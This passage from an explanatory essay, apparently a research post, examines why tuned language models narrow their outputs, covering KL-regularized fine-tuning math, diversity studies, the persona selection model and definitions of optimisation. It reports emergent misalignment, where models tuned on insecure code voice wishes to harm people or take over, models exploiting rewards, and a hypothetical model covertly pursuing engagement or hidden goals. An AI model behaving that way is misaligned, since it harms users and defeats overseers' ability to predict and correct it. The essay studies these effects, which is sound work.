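Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln( p\*(x) / p₀(x) ) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(x) in the objective, the p₀ terms cancel and leave

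J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / p\*(x) )

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is β times the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. So p\* is the unique best policy.

Korbak and colleagues point out that p\* has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base model supplying the prior probabilities and the exponentiated reward serving as the evidence. A model trained to this optimum gives the probabilities that the base model would give if it were conditioned on people rating the text highly, with β setting the strength of the conditioning. They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for thinking about fine-tuning. For the dispute about agents, the Bayesian form means that the same objective can be accurately described as either maximising a reward or revising a prediction, and both descriptions lead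 to the same narrow output.

#### A worked example

Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers. The reward model scores them 1, 0.8 and 0, and β is 0.1. The factors exp(r/β) are then about 22,026, 2,981 and 1. Multiplying each by its base probability and rescaling gives about 0.92 for the first answer, 0.08 for the second and almost nothing for the third. Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.39 bits. The table compares this with weighting the reward less (β = 1) and with lowering the base model's temperature to 0.2 without any reward.

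| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Reward, β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00002 | 0.39 |
| Temperature 0.2, no reward | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.45 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. The third answer in the example meets this condition, though the tuned model would give it only about once in 60,000 attempts. The penalty also does little to discourage complete collapse. The best policy scores 0.938 on the objective and a policy that always gives the first answer scores 0.931, while the base model scores only 0.74.

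#### What happens after an edit

Because the solution applies to whole answers, it also covers the case where someone rewrites the beginning of an answer, as janus did. Given the new beginning, the probability of each possible ending is proportional to the base model's probability for that ending multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the score of the complete edited text. If the familiar ending still scores well after the edit, its probability is still raised, and the text should return to it. We would therefore expect attractors on prompts close to the training data if training has brought the model near this optimum.

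This result helps the sceptics less than it might seem to. At the optimum, the probability of each next word depends on the scores of the endings that the word can lead to. A network could approximate this by looking ahead, or by having learned which words usually came before high scores. In a discussion of ChatGPT's rhymes, Gwern thought that a tuned model plans its rhymes further ahead than a base model does. Christiano guessed that both look ahead equally far, and that tuning adds weight to the continuations the model has already found, since those reliably earned high rewards. Gwern replied that output probabilities might not be enough to distinguish these explanations, because tuning distorts the probabilities too.

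### How rewards differ from a lower temperature

The last two rows of the table differ mainly on the third answer, which the reward model scored at zero. A low temperature makes that answer rarer only because the base model gave it a lower probability, and the reward makes it about 500 times rarer still. The rows are nearly the same for the first two answers, so tuning can look like a drop in temperature.

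Rewards can also change the ranking of the answers. Suppose the rewards are 0.8, 0 and 1, so that the answer least likely under the base model now has the highest reward. At β = 0.1 its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.75, and the probability of the answer that was most likely falls to 0.25. In general, one answer overtakes another when the difference in their rewards exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. Here the difference only has to exceed about 0.09. This could explain why text-davinci-002 ranked random numbers so differently from its base model, if its tuning worked like a reward.

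Preference training could also produce a favourite number by accident. In the example of the 101 equally likely numbers, suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one of them slightly higher than the rest. To give that number a 70% probability, the error has to be about 5.45 times β, which is 0.55 if β is 0.1 but only 0.055 if β is 0.01. If every number's score has a small random error and β is small enough, the number with the largest positive error gets most of the probability. Reward models do make errors, as those of Ouyang and colleagues did.

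The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and developers stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) mentions that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. So we shouldn't infer β from a model's entropy, and the example shows only that small errors can be enough.

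#### When people prefer the familiar

In one situation a reward does act exactly like a lower temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Substituting this into the solution gives

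p\*(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x)/β )

Among answers of equal quality the last factor is constant, so tuning raises each base probability to a power greater than one. If α equals β, the power is 2, which is the same as halving the temperature. A slight preference for typical text is then enough to shift probability toward the more typical of equally good answers, and a request for a joke or story has many of those.

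The test of this idea used 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so part of that preference may reflect real quality. The theory also fits some models' favourite numbers better than others. Davinci slightly preferred 42, so GPT-4o's preference for 42 could be a stronger version of the same tendency, but text-davinci-002's preference for 97 can't be.

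Equal rewards can cause narrowing as well. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that when every correct answer earns the same reward and the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak, the target distribution tends to have a single peak. This is because answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the base model. If the base model gives one correct solution 10% of the time, another 0.1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, a strong reward for correctness removes the wrong answers and leaves the two solutions at about 99% and 1%.

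### The replication at Conjecture

If a KL penalty keeps a tuned model close to its base model, RLHF might cause less collapse than fine-tuning without one. In March 2023, Conjecture researchers reported that text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. They suggested that the penalty in RLHF had kept text-davinci-003 near its base model, and that the supervised fine-tuning behind text-davinci-002 had probably lacked any such restraint.

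On a prompt asking for a number chosen uniformly at random between 1 and 100, the base model, code-davinci-002, had the lowest entropy of the three models. The researchers warned that this result was weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to be answering with a number at all. They also found no collapse on two prompts that imitated a Python session and a command line, formats unlike typical tuning data. They cautioned against drawing conclusions about RLHF from one model's behaviour.

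The same caution applies to the researchers' own few prompts, and to their measure, which Gwern thought too local. Soon after they wrote the post, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less reliable and more concentrated, and they added this to the post. They still claimed only that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people assumed, and that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

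### Which stage of tuning removes the variety

Researchers have since studied models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly released model, on 15 tasks. They generated 16 answers to each prompt, converted each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning, and measured how far apart the representations were.

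Most of the diversity disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward. The version that reasons step by step before answering was tuned on examples from only two other language models, and it lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage. A version tuned on more varied examples lost 38% there and a further 23% in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. By the end of training, the first version had kept 38% of the original diversity and the second 34%.

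Some copies of the base model skipped the other stages and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These kept 93% on average, even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. In theory, maximising reward without a penalty ends in complete collapse, so training must have stopped well short of the optimum in these models.

This supports Christiano's remark in the earlier debate that almost all the differences janus had described came from supervised fine-tuning. If two similar authors wrote all the text used at that stage, a model that gives narrow answers is predicting that text accurately, and we don't need a reward to explain them, let alone a goal. It also means that "preference training" is too specific a name for the cause.

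In other measurements, the effect is spread more evenly across training stages. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same family, to sample from a given distribution and compared that with the distribution it produced. The share of probability in the wrong place was 24% in the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. This share also rose sharply in Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised, without RLHF. Further training on ordinary text seems harmless. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens of code and other non-instruction text sampled about as well as its base model, while the instruction-tuned version was much worse.

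Some of the lost variety came from the model no longer giving wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so developers who choose between models by comparing single stories would pick the narrower one.

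### Recovering the variety

If narrowing depended on what counts as the best reply to a particular request, a different request should bring back some of the variety. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy based on this idea. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. The most likely reply to the first request is the most stereotyped joke, but the most likely reply to the second is a list, which would be a poor one if all five jokes were the same.

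Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for answers with their probabilities made its poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internal scores. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving California and Texas. When the researchers asked for states with probabilities and averaged ten replies, the distribution was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text like those developers use for pretraining. Users can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%, which increases diversity further.

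Most of the method's benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once, and the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with simply asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers without the probabilities and 87.2% with them. A small Llama model did slightly better with them.

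Jang and colleagues also found that a tuned model was more accurate at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. The model put about half its probability in the wrong place when it sampled one answer per call, but was only 3% off when it described the whole distribution in one call. On real opinion surveys, the error was 22% for description and 46% for the usual method of asking the model to answer in the role of many different people.

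These results weaken the impression that tuning erases the alternatives, although Li and colleagues' finding that tuned models predict ordinary text less well suggests that some knowledge is lost. The results also count against the idea that the model is pursuing its favourite joke, because asking for five jokes removes much of the preference without changing the model or the consequences of telling a joke. A goal of answering each request well would stay the same under either wording, but that is the goal OpenAI intended, and the favourite joke is only a by-product of it.

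Other remedies change the training. Christiano identified that a reward cannot depend on how often the model gives an answer, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to correct this by dividing the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it. An outcome then earns less as it becomes more common. Outcomes end up with probabilities in proportion to their rewards, so 101 equally good numbers would be equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues instead rescale the rewards so that the target distribution includes all the good answers. *PRISM* (2026) gives developers a control for how varied the samples are, which helps reinforcement learning because a model that keeps repeating one solution has little to learn from. Weakening the KL penalty can also broaden the range of answers, but according to *SAGE* (2026) it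 often makes training unstable and leads models to exploit the reward.

### Collapse far from the training prompts

Christiano's account is strongest for the kinds of request that OpenAI tuned its models to answer. Training maximises the objective on average over a particular collection of prompts. A prompt unlike any of these gets no reward or penalty, so the formula doesn't directly determine how the model responds to it. The response depends on how the changes to the network generalise. janus's greentext about LaMDA's attorney was interesting because its prompt seemed to be of this kind.

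A general habit of sticking to the most likely answer would carry over to other prompts, as Christiano suggested, and some of the newer evidence is consistent with this. Jang and colleagues took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version and added back a fraction of it. Sampling worsened steadily as the fraction grew, and kept worsening up to 25% beyond the released model. The narrowing therefore behaves like a general effect of the tuning update that developers can turn up or down. But when Karouzos and colleagues took models straight to reinforcement learning, the models kept about all of their variety in stories, which the rewards did not cover. Narrowing doesn't always spread beyond the prompts that cause it, and nobody has established when it will.

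It is harder still to explain which answer a model will settle on. Scaling up the base model's scores might be enough to explain the greentext, because the attorney also left in most of the stories that Conjecture sampled from davinci, but it would not have produced text-davinci-002's 97. An error in the ratings or a handful of examples in the tuning data could have produced it. Because the developers had published one model's post-training data, Hamilton and Mimno could trace its recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in that data (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the data for text-davinci-002, so outside researchers cannot look for the source of the 97 or for tuning stories in which somebody leaves early.

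## The case that the model still predicts, but a single character

The tuned model may have anon leave early in the greentext even if nobody does so in its tuning examples. A reader who replied to janus in 2022 thought that tuning had changed the kind of world the model expects its text to come from, and that the model was still predicting what comes next in that world. If training had penalized hostile or unhinged exchanges, they would be rare there. A conversation in which an attorney tells a Google engineer that machines have no rights is close to becoming hostile or unhinged, and the reader thought anon was more likely to leave than the conversation was to turn suddenly calm.

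janus had suspected that the tuned model was no longer a simulator, and Christiano thought it had learned to stick to its best answer. On this third view the model is still a simulator, but it expects far fewer worlds or speakers than it did before.

### Attractors as ordinary events in a narrower world

The reader asked janus to imagine a base model whose training text contained far too much equivocation. Asked "Are bugs real?", such a model would answer that opinions differ, because people in its training text nearly always answer that way. That would give us no reason to think it was pursuing equivocation. The reader suggested that tuning has the same effect without replacing the training text, since it makes whatever gets high ratings much more common in the world the model predicts.

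This also offers an explanation for janus's edits. An inserted sentence may be improbable, but what follows it still comes from a world where the usual things usually happen, so the text drifts back to them. The reader interrupted a wedding toast with "you are a murderer" and reported that the text became wholesome again. Guests at a real wedding would probably also return to the toast after an outburst, without anyone needing to steer them.

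The same explanation applies to the section break before the unrelated wedding. When an opening is far from anything the model would predict, ending the story may be the easiest way back to familiar text. The reader expected a base model to do something similar with a story that was unlikely enough under its own predictions, though less reliably, because those predictions reflect more uncertainty about which world the text comes from.

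The random numbers were harder to explain, as the reader admitted. The best suggestion was that the model's greater confidence about its world had somehow spread to whatever it uses to handle randomness. The reader also worried, reasonably, that the framing might explain too much, because for any recurring output we can describe a world in which that output is common, including one where people end their summaries with "pls halp". The view has content only if its proponents specify in advance what tuning should leave unchanged.

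### The speaker and the coin

Gwern's version builds on a suggestion from a commenter called xuan, who described a base model as a mixture of speakers that in effect picks a conversational goal and then the words that serve it. Text on the internet comes from a vast number of people, so a base model has to infer from the prompt who is writing. Tuning data reflects a single standard of what is good, so according to Gwern the tuned model behaves as if every prompt began with a label naming one particular agent, and it no longer has to infer which one. Gwern described this agent as a clerk who follows instructions slavishly, equivocates and fixates on one answer.

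Removing doubt about the speaker leaves other kinds of doubt alone. If X is the text and Z is the speaker, the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

H(X) = I(X; Z) + H(X | Z)

Output entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that would disappear if we knew who was speaking and the uncertainty that would remain. Suppose there are ten equally likely speakers, each with a different favourite number that they always give. The entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and knowing the speaker removes all of it. If all ten instead report the toss of a fair coin, the entropy is one bit, and knowing the speaker removes none of it.

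Gwern used this distinction to explain why text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly distributed random numbers when it continued a Python session. A Python interpreter produces the same kind of output whoever is typing, so the model's certainty about the typist doesn't affect the numbers. Gwern also predicted that a model tuned on Python 3 sessions would stop predicting Python 2 code, because the one agent it models never uses Python 2.

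The Python result is weaker support than it seems, because a lower temperature would also leave equal odds equal. A loaded coin would be a better test. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that has settled on one honest speaker should still predict heads with 70% probability, whereas halving the temperature would raise this to about 84%. The Python numbers also changed somewhat, as they were less even than those of code-davinci-002, the probable base model.

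janus's dice prompts count against Gwern more directly. Uncertainty about a fair die should have survived tuning, and yet text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. janus remarked that the model must be simulating either a weighted die or a dishonest reporter. The dishonest reporter would rescue the single-agent account, but only by adding a trait to the agent after seeing the result.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that when models were asked to choose a number themselves, instruction tuning made their choices less evenly distributed in all 15 pairs of models compared. Gwern's account would predict this if the one remaining speaker has favourite numbers.

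Gwern also proposed a remedy that would test the idea, in which developers attach an identity to each rater's answers during tuning. If a hundred numbered raters each rolled a die and reported a number between 1 and 10, the model could memorise their answers. A user could then ask for the answer of Rater 101, who doesn't exist. The model would have no memorised answer for this rater, but it would have learned that raters' numbers are spread about evenly, so its own answers should be too. A model that had only learned to give its most likely answer would give the same number for every new rater. Gwern reported no trial of this proposal.

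### Matching frequencies

All of this assumes that a network trained to predict will reproduce how often each outcome happens, rather than always pick the most likely one. A 2023 discussion under *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which treats language models as predictors, gave an example. Suppose 60% of the items in a dataset are labeled A and 40% are labeled B, and everything else about the items is replaced with noise, so the inputs carry no information. The most accurate strategy is to always answer A, which is correct 60% of the time. Large networks instead learn to answer A for about 60% of items and B for about 40%, which is correct only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

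A critic asked how this differed from ordinary training, whose penalty is already lowest when a network assigns 60% to A and 40% to B. That penalty explains why sampling from the network would give both labels. But if the network assigned exactly those probabilities to every item, its top answer would always be A. Surprisingly, its top answers vary in the right proportion even without sampling, so it reproduces the pattern of the data but is somewhat less accurate.

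If language models behave the same way, narrow answers suggest that the tuning examples were narrow, as they were for the Olmo 3 version tuned on text from only two other models. This explanation fits GPT-4o less well, because it always gave the likelier answer when Jang and colleagues asked for a 70/30 split. The 60/40 example comes from networks that assign labels, so it doesn't show how much of the tendency to match frequencies remains after training on rewards.

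### The persona selection model

The most developed form of the view comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one called the Assistant. When users talk to a chatbot, they are mostly talking to this character. The researchers say the idea is not original to them and credit janus, among others.

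In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible Assistants, such as a helpful one, a rude one and a manipulative one. Each training example is evidence about which of them is speaking. Examples that a given Assistant would be likely to produce raise its probability, and the others lose ground:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

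Korbak and colleagues described tuning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update on whole texts. On the single-character view, the update is on who wrote them, so it also affects responses to prompts unlike those in training, because a character's traits apply everywhere.

Suppose the model starts out 90% sure that the Assistant is a careful programmer, with a 9% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Developers then train it on programs with security holes, each of which a careful programmer would write 0.1% of the time, a careless one 5% of the time and a malicious one 20% of the time. After one example, the probabilities are 12% careful, 61% careless and 27% malicious. After two, the malicious character is the most likely at 64%, and after five its probability is 99%. The model has become almost certain of one character without any reward, and it should behave maliciously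 even in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

Tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior much more broadly. Models tuned to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect mostly disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since complying with such a request is little evidence of the programmer's character. In another experiment, a model tuned to use archaic bird names then answered other questions as though it were the 19th century, for example stating that the United States has 38 states.

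Sharpening the base model's answers would not link birds to the number of states. This is the clearest case where the character view predicts something the sharpening account does not explain.

Interpretability evidence can help show whether tuning builds the Assistant from new parts. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and adding one to the activations makes the trait stronger. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pretraining still change the behaviour of the fully tuned model, which supports the view that tuning selects the Assistant rather than building it. Marks and colleagues also mention a comparison in which under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. But they warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which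 would bias the evidence in favour of their view.

#### Whether the evidence could have gone the other way

A critic in the comments on *the persona selection model* argued that, for most of its evidence, the opposite result would have seemed to support it just as well. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean no harm, so if tuning on insecure code had left a language model benign, a supporter could have said that the model had correctly inferred that the programmer was careless. The critic wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

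Marks replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness, because the flaws appeared for no apparent reason in answers to simple requests. He also argued that the relevant comparison is with the same model before tuning. This matters in the worked example above, where one example raises the probability of a malicious programmer from 1% to 27%, even though a careless one is still more likely. The critic still disputed how strange the code was, but accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The demand for advance predictions still seems right, because the formula's result depends on numbers that nobody measures beforehand.

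#### More than one Assistant

Marks and colleagues expect tuning to leave a distribution over Assistants, which the conversation narrows further, so "a single character" slightly overstates their proposal. They use this distribution to explain why a long series of examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can make a model comply with the next one. It would also fit janus's observation that text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts.

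They add that tuned models usually write like base models when taken out of the chat format. Given the bare line "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a data file instead of writing a poem. The predictor therefore appears to be intact, but that is hard to reconcile with the loss of predictive skill that Li and colleagues measured. A model that has become too sure it is predicting an assistant should do worse on some text, but the tuned models also did worse on assistant conversations, where that assumption should help.

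### A coin that lands on the preferred side

If the Assistant is only a character, its preferences should affect only what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished message from a user. The user offers two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and says a coin toss will decide between them, but the message ends just before the result. In one example, heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, its base model usually gave heads and tails about 50% each.

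This result contradicts the simplest form of Gwern's account, in which uncertainty about a coin survives tuning. Lowering the base model's temperature wouldn't produce it. Post-training normally adjusts only the Assistant's words, so the ordinary training signal doesn't apply to this part of the conversation either.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on openly available models, using 400 items balanced to cancel out any bias towards the word "heads" or the first task. Base models gave the two sides nearly equal probability, with one mild exception. Among tuned models, the bias towards the harmless task generally grew with size, although one small Gemma model slightly favoured the other task. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless side about 83% of the probability, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B.

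Nguyen considered whether tuning had only taught the models what users are like. But safety training contains many harmful requests, so this should have led the models to expect more harmful tasks, which is the opposite of the result. The tilt also changed with the Assistant's character. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the harmful side of the coin after further tuning on reckless advice about sports or finance, even though the users' messages in that data were harmless. The more a model disliked a harmful task when asked about it directly, the more that task tended to tilt its coin.

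In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct the tilt appeared at the DPO stage, where the training pairs ranked answers in conversations. A related model went through the same stages, but its DPO pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, and its coin stayed nearly fair. So narrowing alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the tilt, which depends on what kind of conduct the training favoured.

A similar bias affects the Assistant's own choices. In *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to pick leisure activities at random, ignoring its preferences. How often it picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how highly it had rated that activity. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a tool that tossed a fair coin. It was 0.53 with a tool that only returned the time, because the model often checked the time before deciding what the reading would mean. The ratings may partly reflect what the model thinks is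 best for the user, so they aren't necessarily its own preferences.

No coin exists outside the text of the unfinished message, so whichever side the model writes becomes the result. Because that result determines which task comes next, the model's prediction here also works as a choice.

Nguyen offers two explanations for the tilt. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's predictions about other speakers while the predictor remains neutral. Or tuning may have given the predictor preferences, so that the character can no longer be separated from it. The experiments are consistent with both, and Nguyen suggests tuning models into other distinct characters to see whether the tilt changes with the character.

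### Where the goals go

In the discussion under *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a critic doubted that a model's statements are good markers of agency. The critic argued that a model that writes "I want money" has shown that it can predict what somebody who wants money would write. If the model were secretly an agent, it would depart from good prediction in ways that consistently steered towards some goal. The respondent agreed that such statements mostly don't test whether a model is a predictor, although a change in them between training methods might be informative. But the respondent said they do show how agentic the predicted character is, which matters because a model could be accurately predicting a malicious one.

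On this view, the goals belong to the character, and they can still have effects. Another commenter on the persona selection model pointed out that predictions can be used for steering. If a model writes the commands it predicts a person would choose in a moral dilemma, and software runs them, then the prediction determines which command runs.

Suppose the shop's chatbot predicts a salesperson who offers discounts in order to make sales. If the conversation shows that discounts have stopped leading to sales, that salesperson's most likely next message no longer offers one. The chatbot's outputs are estimates of what text would come next, and they also change when the outcomes change, so it meets the definitions of both a predictor and a goal-directed policy.

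Low entropy doesn't help to distinguish a character with goals from one without. A model that is certain it is continuing the announcements of a speaking clock has almost no output entropy, though the clock has no goals. The model could be just as certain about the moves of a strong chess player in a forced win, who does have a goal. In both cases, low entropy shows how sure the model is about what the character will do next.

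Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of the agency in a tuned model. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the model runs the simulation and only the characters in it want anything. At the other, the model is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People in the field illustrate this idea with a masked monster called a shoggoth. A simple mechanism that switches between characters falls between these extremes. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. It would then be pursuing engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

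They also consider a story that tends towards a certain ending without any character wanting it. This describes the wedding parties well, because the guests could be ordinary predicted characters and the tendency towards a wedding would belong to the narrative.

Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to account for most of the agency mainly because adapting an existing character is an easy way for training to succeed. But networks have learned to play Go from scratch, with no human text to borrow characters from, so training on rewards can produce agency of another kind. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create more opportunity for this, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

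A reader who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development, thought that heavy reinforcement learning would break down the distinction between the Assistant and the model. Marks took this to mean that something descended from the Assistant would remain but would no longer resemble any character in the pretraining text, as a bat's wing no longer resembles the forelimb it evolved from. We could then no longer predict its goals from what we know about people or fictional characters.

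## Whether hitting a narrow target counts as optimisation

People suspected tuned models of having goals because these models, like optimisers, turn many starting points into a few results. How much that resemblance shows depends on what optimisation is, and *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers seeking a formal definition, says the field has no accepted one. One influential proposal judges a system by how unlikely its results are, and another by how reliably it returns to them after a disturbance. A collapsed model can qualify as an optimiser under both. Other researchers think the question can only be settled by examining how the system works inside.

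### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by how much the agent prefers it, then work out how likely an outcome at least as good would have been without any optimisation:

bits = log₂( 1 / P₀(outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one) )

P₀ is the baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimising.

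Suppose one in 1,024 of a base model's stories ends at a wedding, and a tuned model, like the one in Christiano's anecdote, ends every story at one. If we rank wedding endings above all others and use the base model as the baseline, each of the tuned model's stories scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. A model that ended 70% of its stories at a wedding would average 7 bits. Its other stories would score zero, because every possible ending ranks at least as high as theirs.

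Nothing else in the stories affects the score, so the rest can vary freely. Yudkowsky describes the quantity as a kind of entropy relative to a preference ordering. An optimiser reduces disorder in the things it has preferences about and may leave it unchanged or increase it elsewhere.

The score is assigned to an outcome, regardless of what produced it. One base-model story in 1,024 also ends at a wedding and scores 10 bits by luck. The scores distinguish the two models only over many stories, where the base model averages about 0.01 bits.

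The number of bits also depends on the ranking and the baseline. If we rank stories by how happily they end, and a quarter of the base model's stories end at least as happily as a wedding, the same wedding scores 2 bits. The baseline matters even more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2^7,800 possible 500-token strings. If the baseline made all of them equally likely, and 2^1,500 of them were sensible stories, a base model would score about 6,300 bits for writing a sensible story, and the weddings would add 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, uses as its baseline our beliefs about what would happen if we did nothing or took some default action. For a tuned model, the natural default is the base model, but the score then measures what tuning changed, which may differ from anything the model does while it writes.

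Any model that ends every story at a wedding must have a KL divergence of at least 10 bits from the base model. The closest such model is the base model conditioned on a wedding ending, which writes wedding stories in the same relative proportions as the base model. Someone could get nearly the same result without tuning by prompting the base model with the announcement of a collection of stories for a bridal magazine. Those stories would score close to 10 bits each against the unprompted model, even though the person who chose the prompt selected the ending.

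### The jammed printer

To use the formula, we need to know what the agent prefers. With the over-optimised model, people could infer a preference for weddings only from the weddings in its output. If we can infer the ranking from the result, any object that always produces the same result scores well. Suppose an office printer holds 1,024 documents and has jammed so that it prints number 612 whatever anyone requests. If we rank document 612 highest, the printer scores 10 bits on every job, as many as the wedding model.

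Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make a general version of this objection in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). We can assign almost any system a "behavioral objective", the objective it appears to optimise. For a brick or a bottle cap, this may be just a function that equals 1 when the object does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The object maximises that function perfectly, but we learn nothing from this.

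Yudkowsky recognised this problem. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking string, he asked, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He answered that a claim about what a mind wants is worth making only if it shortens the description of what happens afterwards by more bits than it takes to state the claim.

This rule is too lenient when applied to the printer. Specifying document 612 out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and the statement saves 10 bits on every later job it predicts. After one job, the claim has saved at most as many bits as it took to specify the document, and supposing that the printer has a goal takes further bits. After a hundred jobs, it has saved 1,000 bits. Choosing the ranking after the fact is therefore a serious fault when there is only one result to explain, but it matters little when there are hundreds.

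The printer fails another of Yudkowsky's conditions, that there be no better description of the system that leaves out optimisation. His example is a coin that always lands heads. We could say that the coin wants to land heads, but "it always lands heads" predicts just as much and assumes less. He thought that describing a system as an optimiser works better than describing its mechanism when we can disturb the system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow final result.

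By this standard, text-davinci-002's stock answer to "Are bugs real?" is similar to the coin, since "it gives this paragraph" predicts nearly everything. The wedding stories are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because a reader could have predicted the ending but not the plot. But "its stories end at weddings" is also a short description that mentions no wants, so a supporter of the goal reading would have to name a further prediction that follows from the model wanting weddings.

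A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a different weakness. Ten bits means that an outcome this good had a probability of 1/1,024 without an optimiser, but the strength of the evidence for an optimiser also depends on how likely an optimiser was to produce that outcome. If we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that there was none. Similarly, the over-optimised summaries that ended in "pls halp" were improbable, but that is no evidence that the model was trying to write good summaries.

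Yudkowsky's test also depends on who applies it. He accepted that a powerful enough mind could predict people as we predict machinery, without needing to think of them as having aims. Anyone with a language model's weights is partly in this position, because at temperature 0 they can find out each word in advance by running the model. Whether a collapsed model counts as optimising would then depend on whether the person applying the test has its weights.

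### Returning to the target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint tries to define optimisation without referring to preferences or minds. He calls a system optimising if it tends to move to a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later corrections still bring it to the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

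Flint tested the definition on physical systems where intuitions are unclear.

| System | Optimising system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push |
| The same ball, with a robot programmed to get it there | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also move the ball over a barrier |
| Billiard balls in motion | No | Moving one ball changes where they come to rest |
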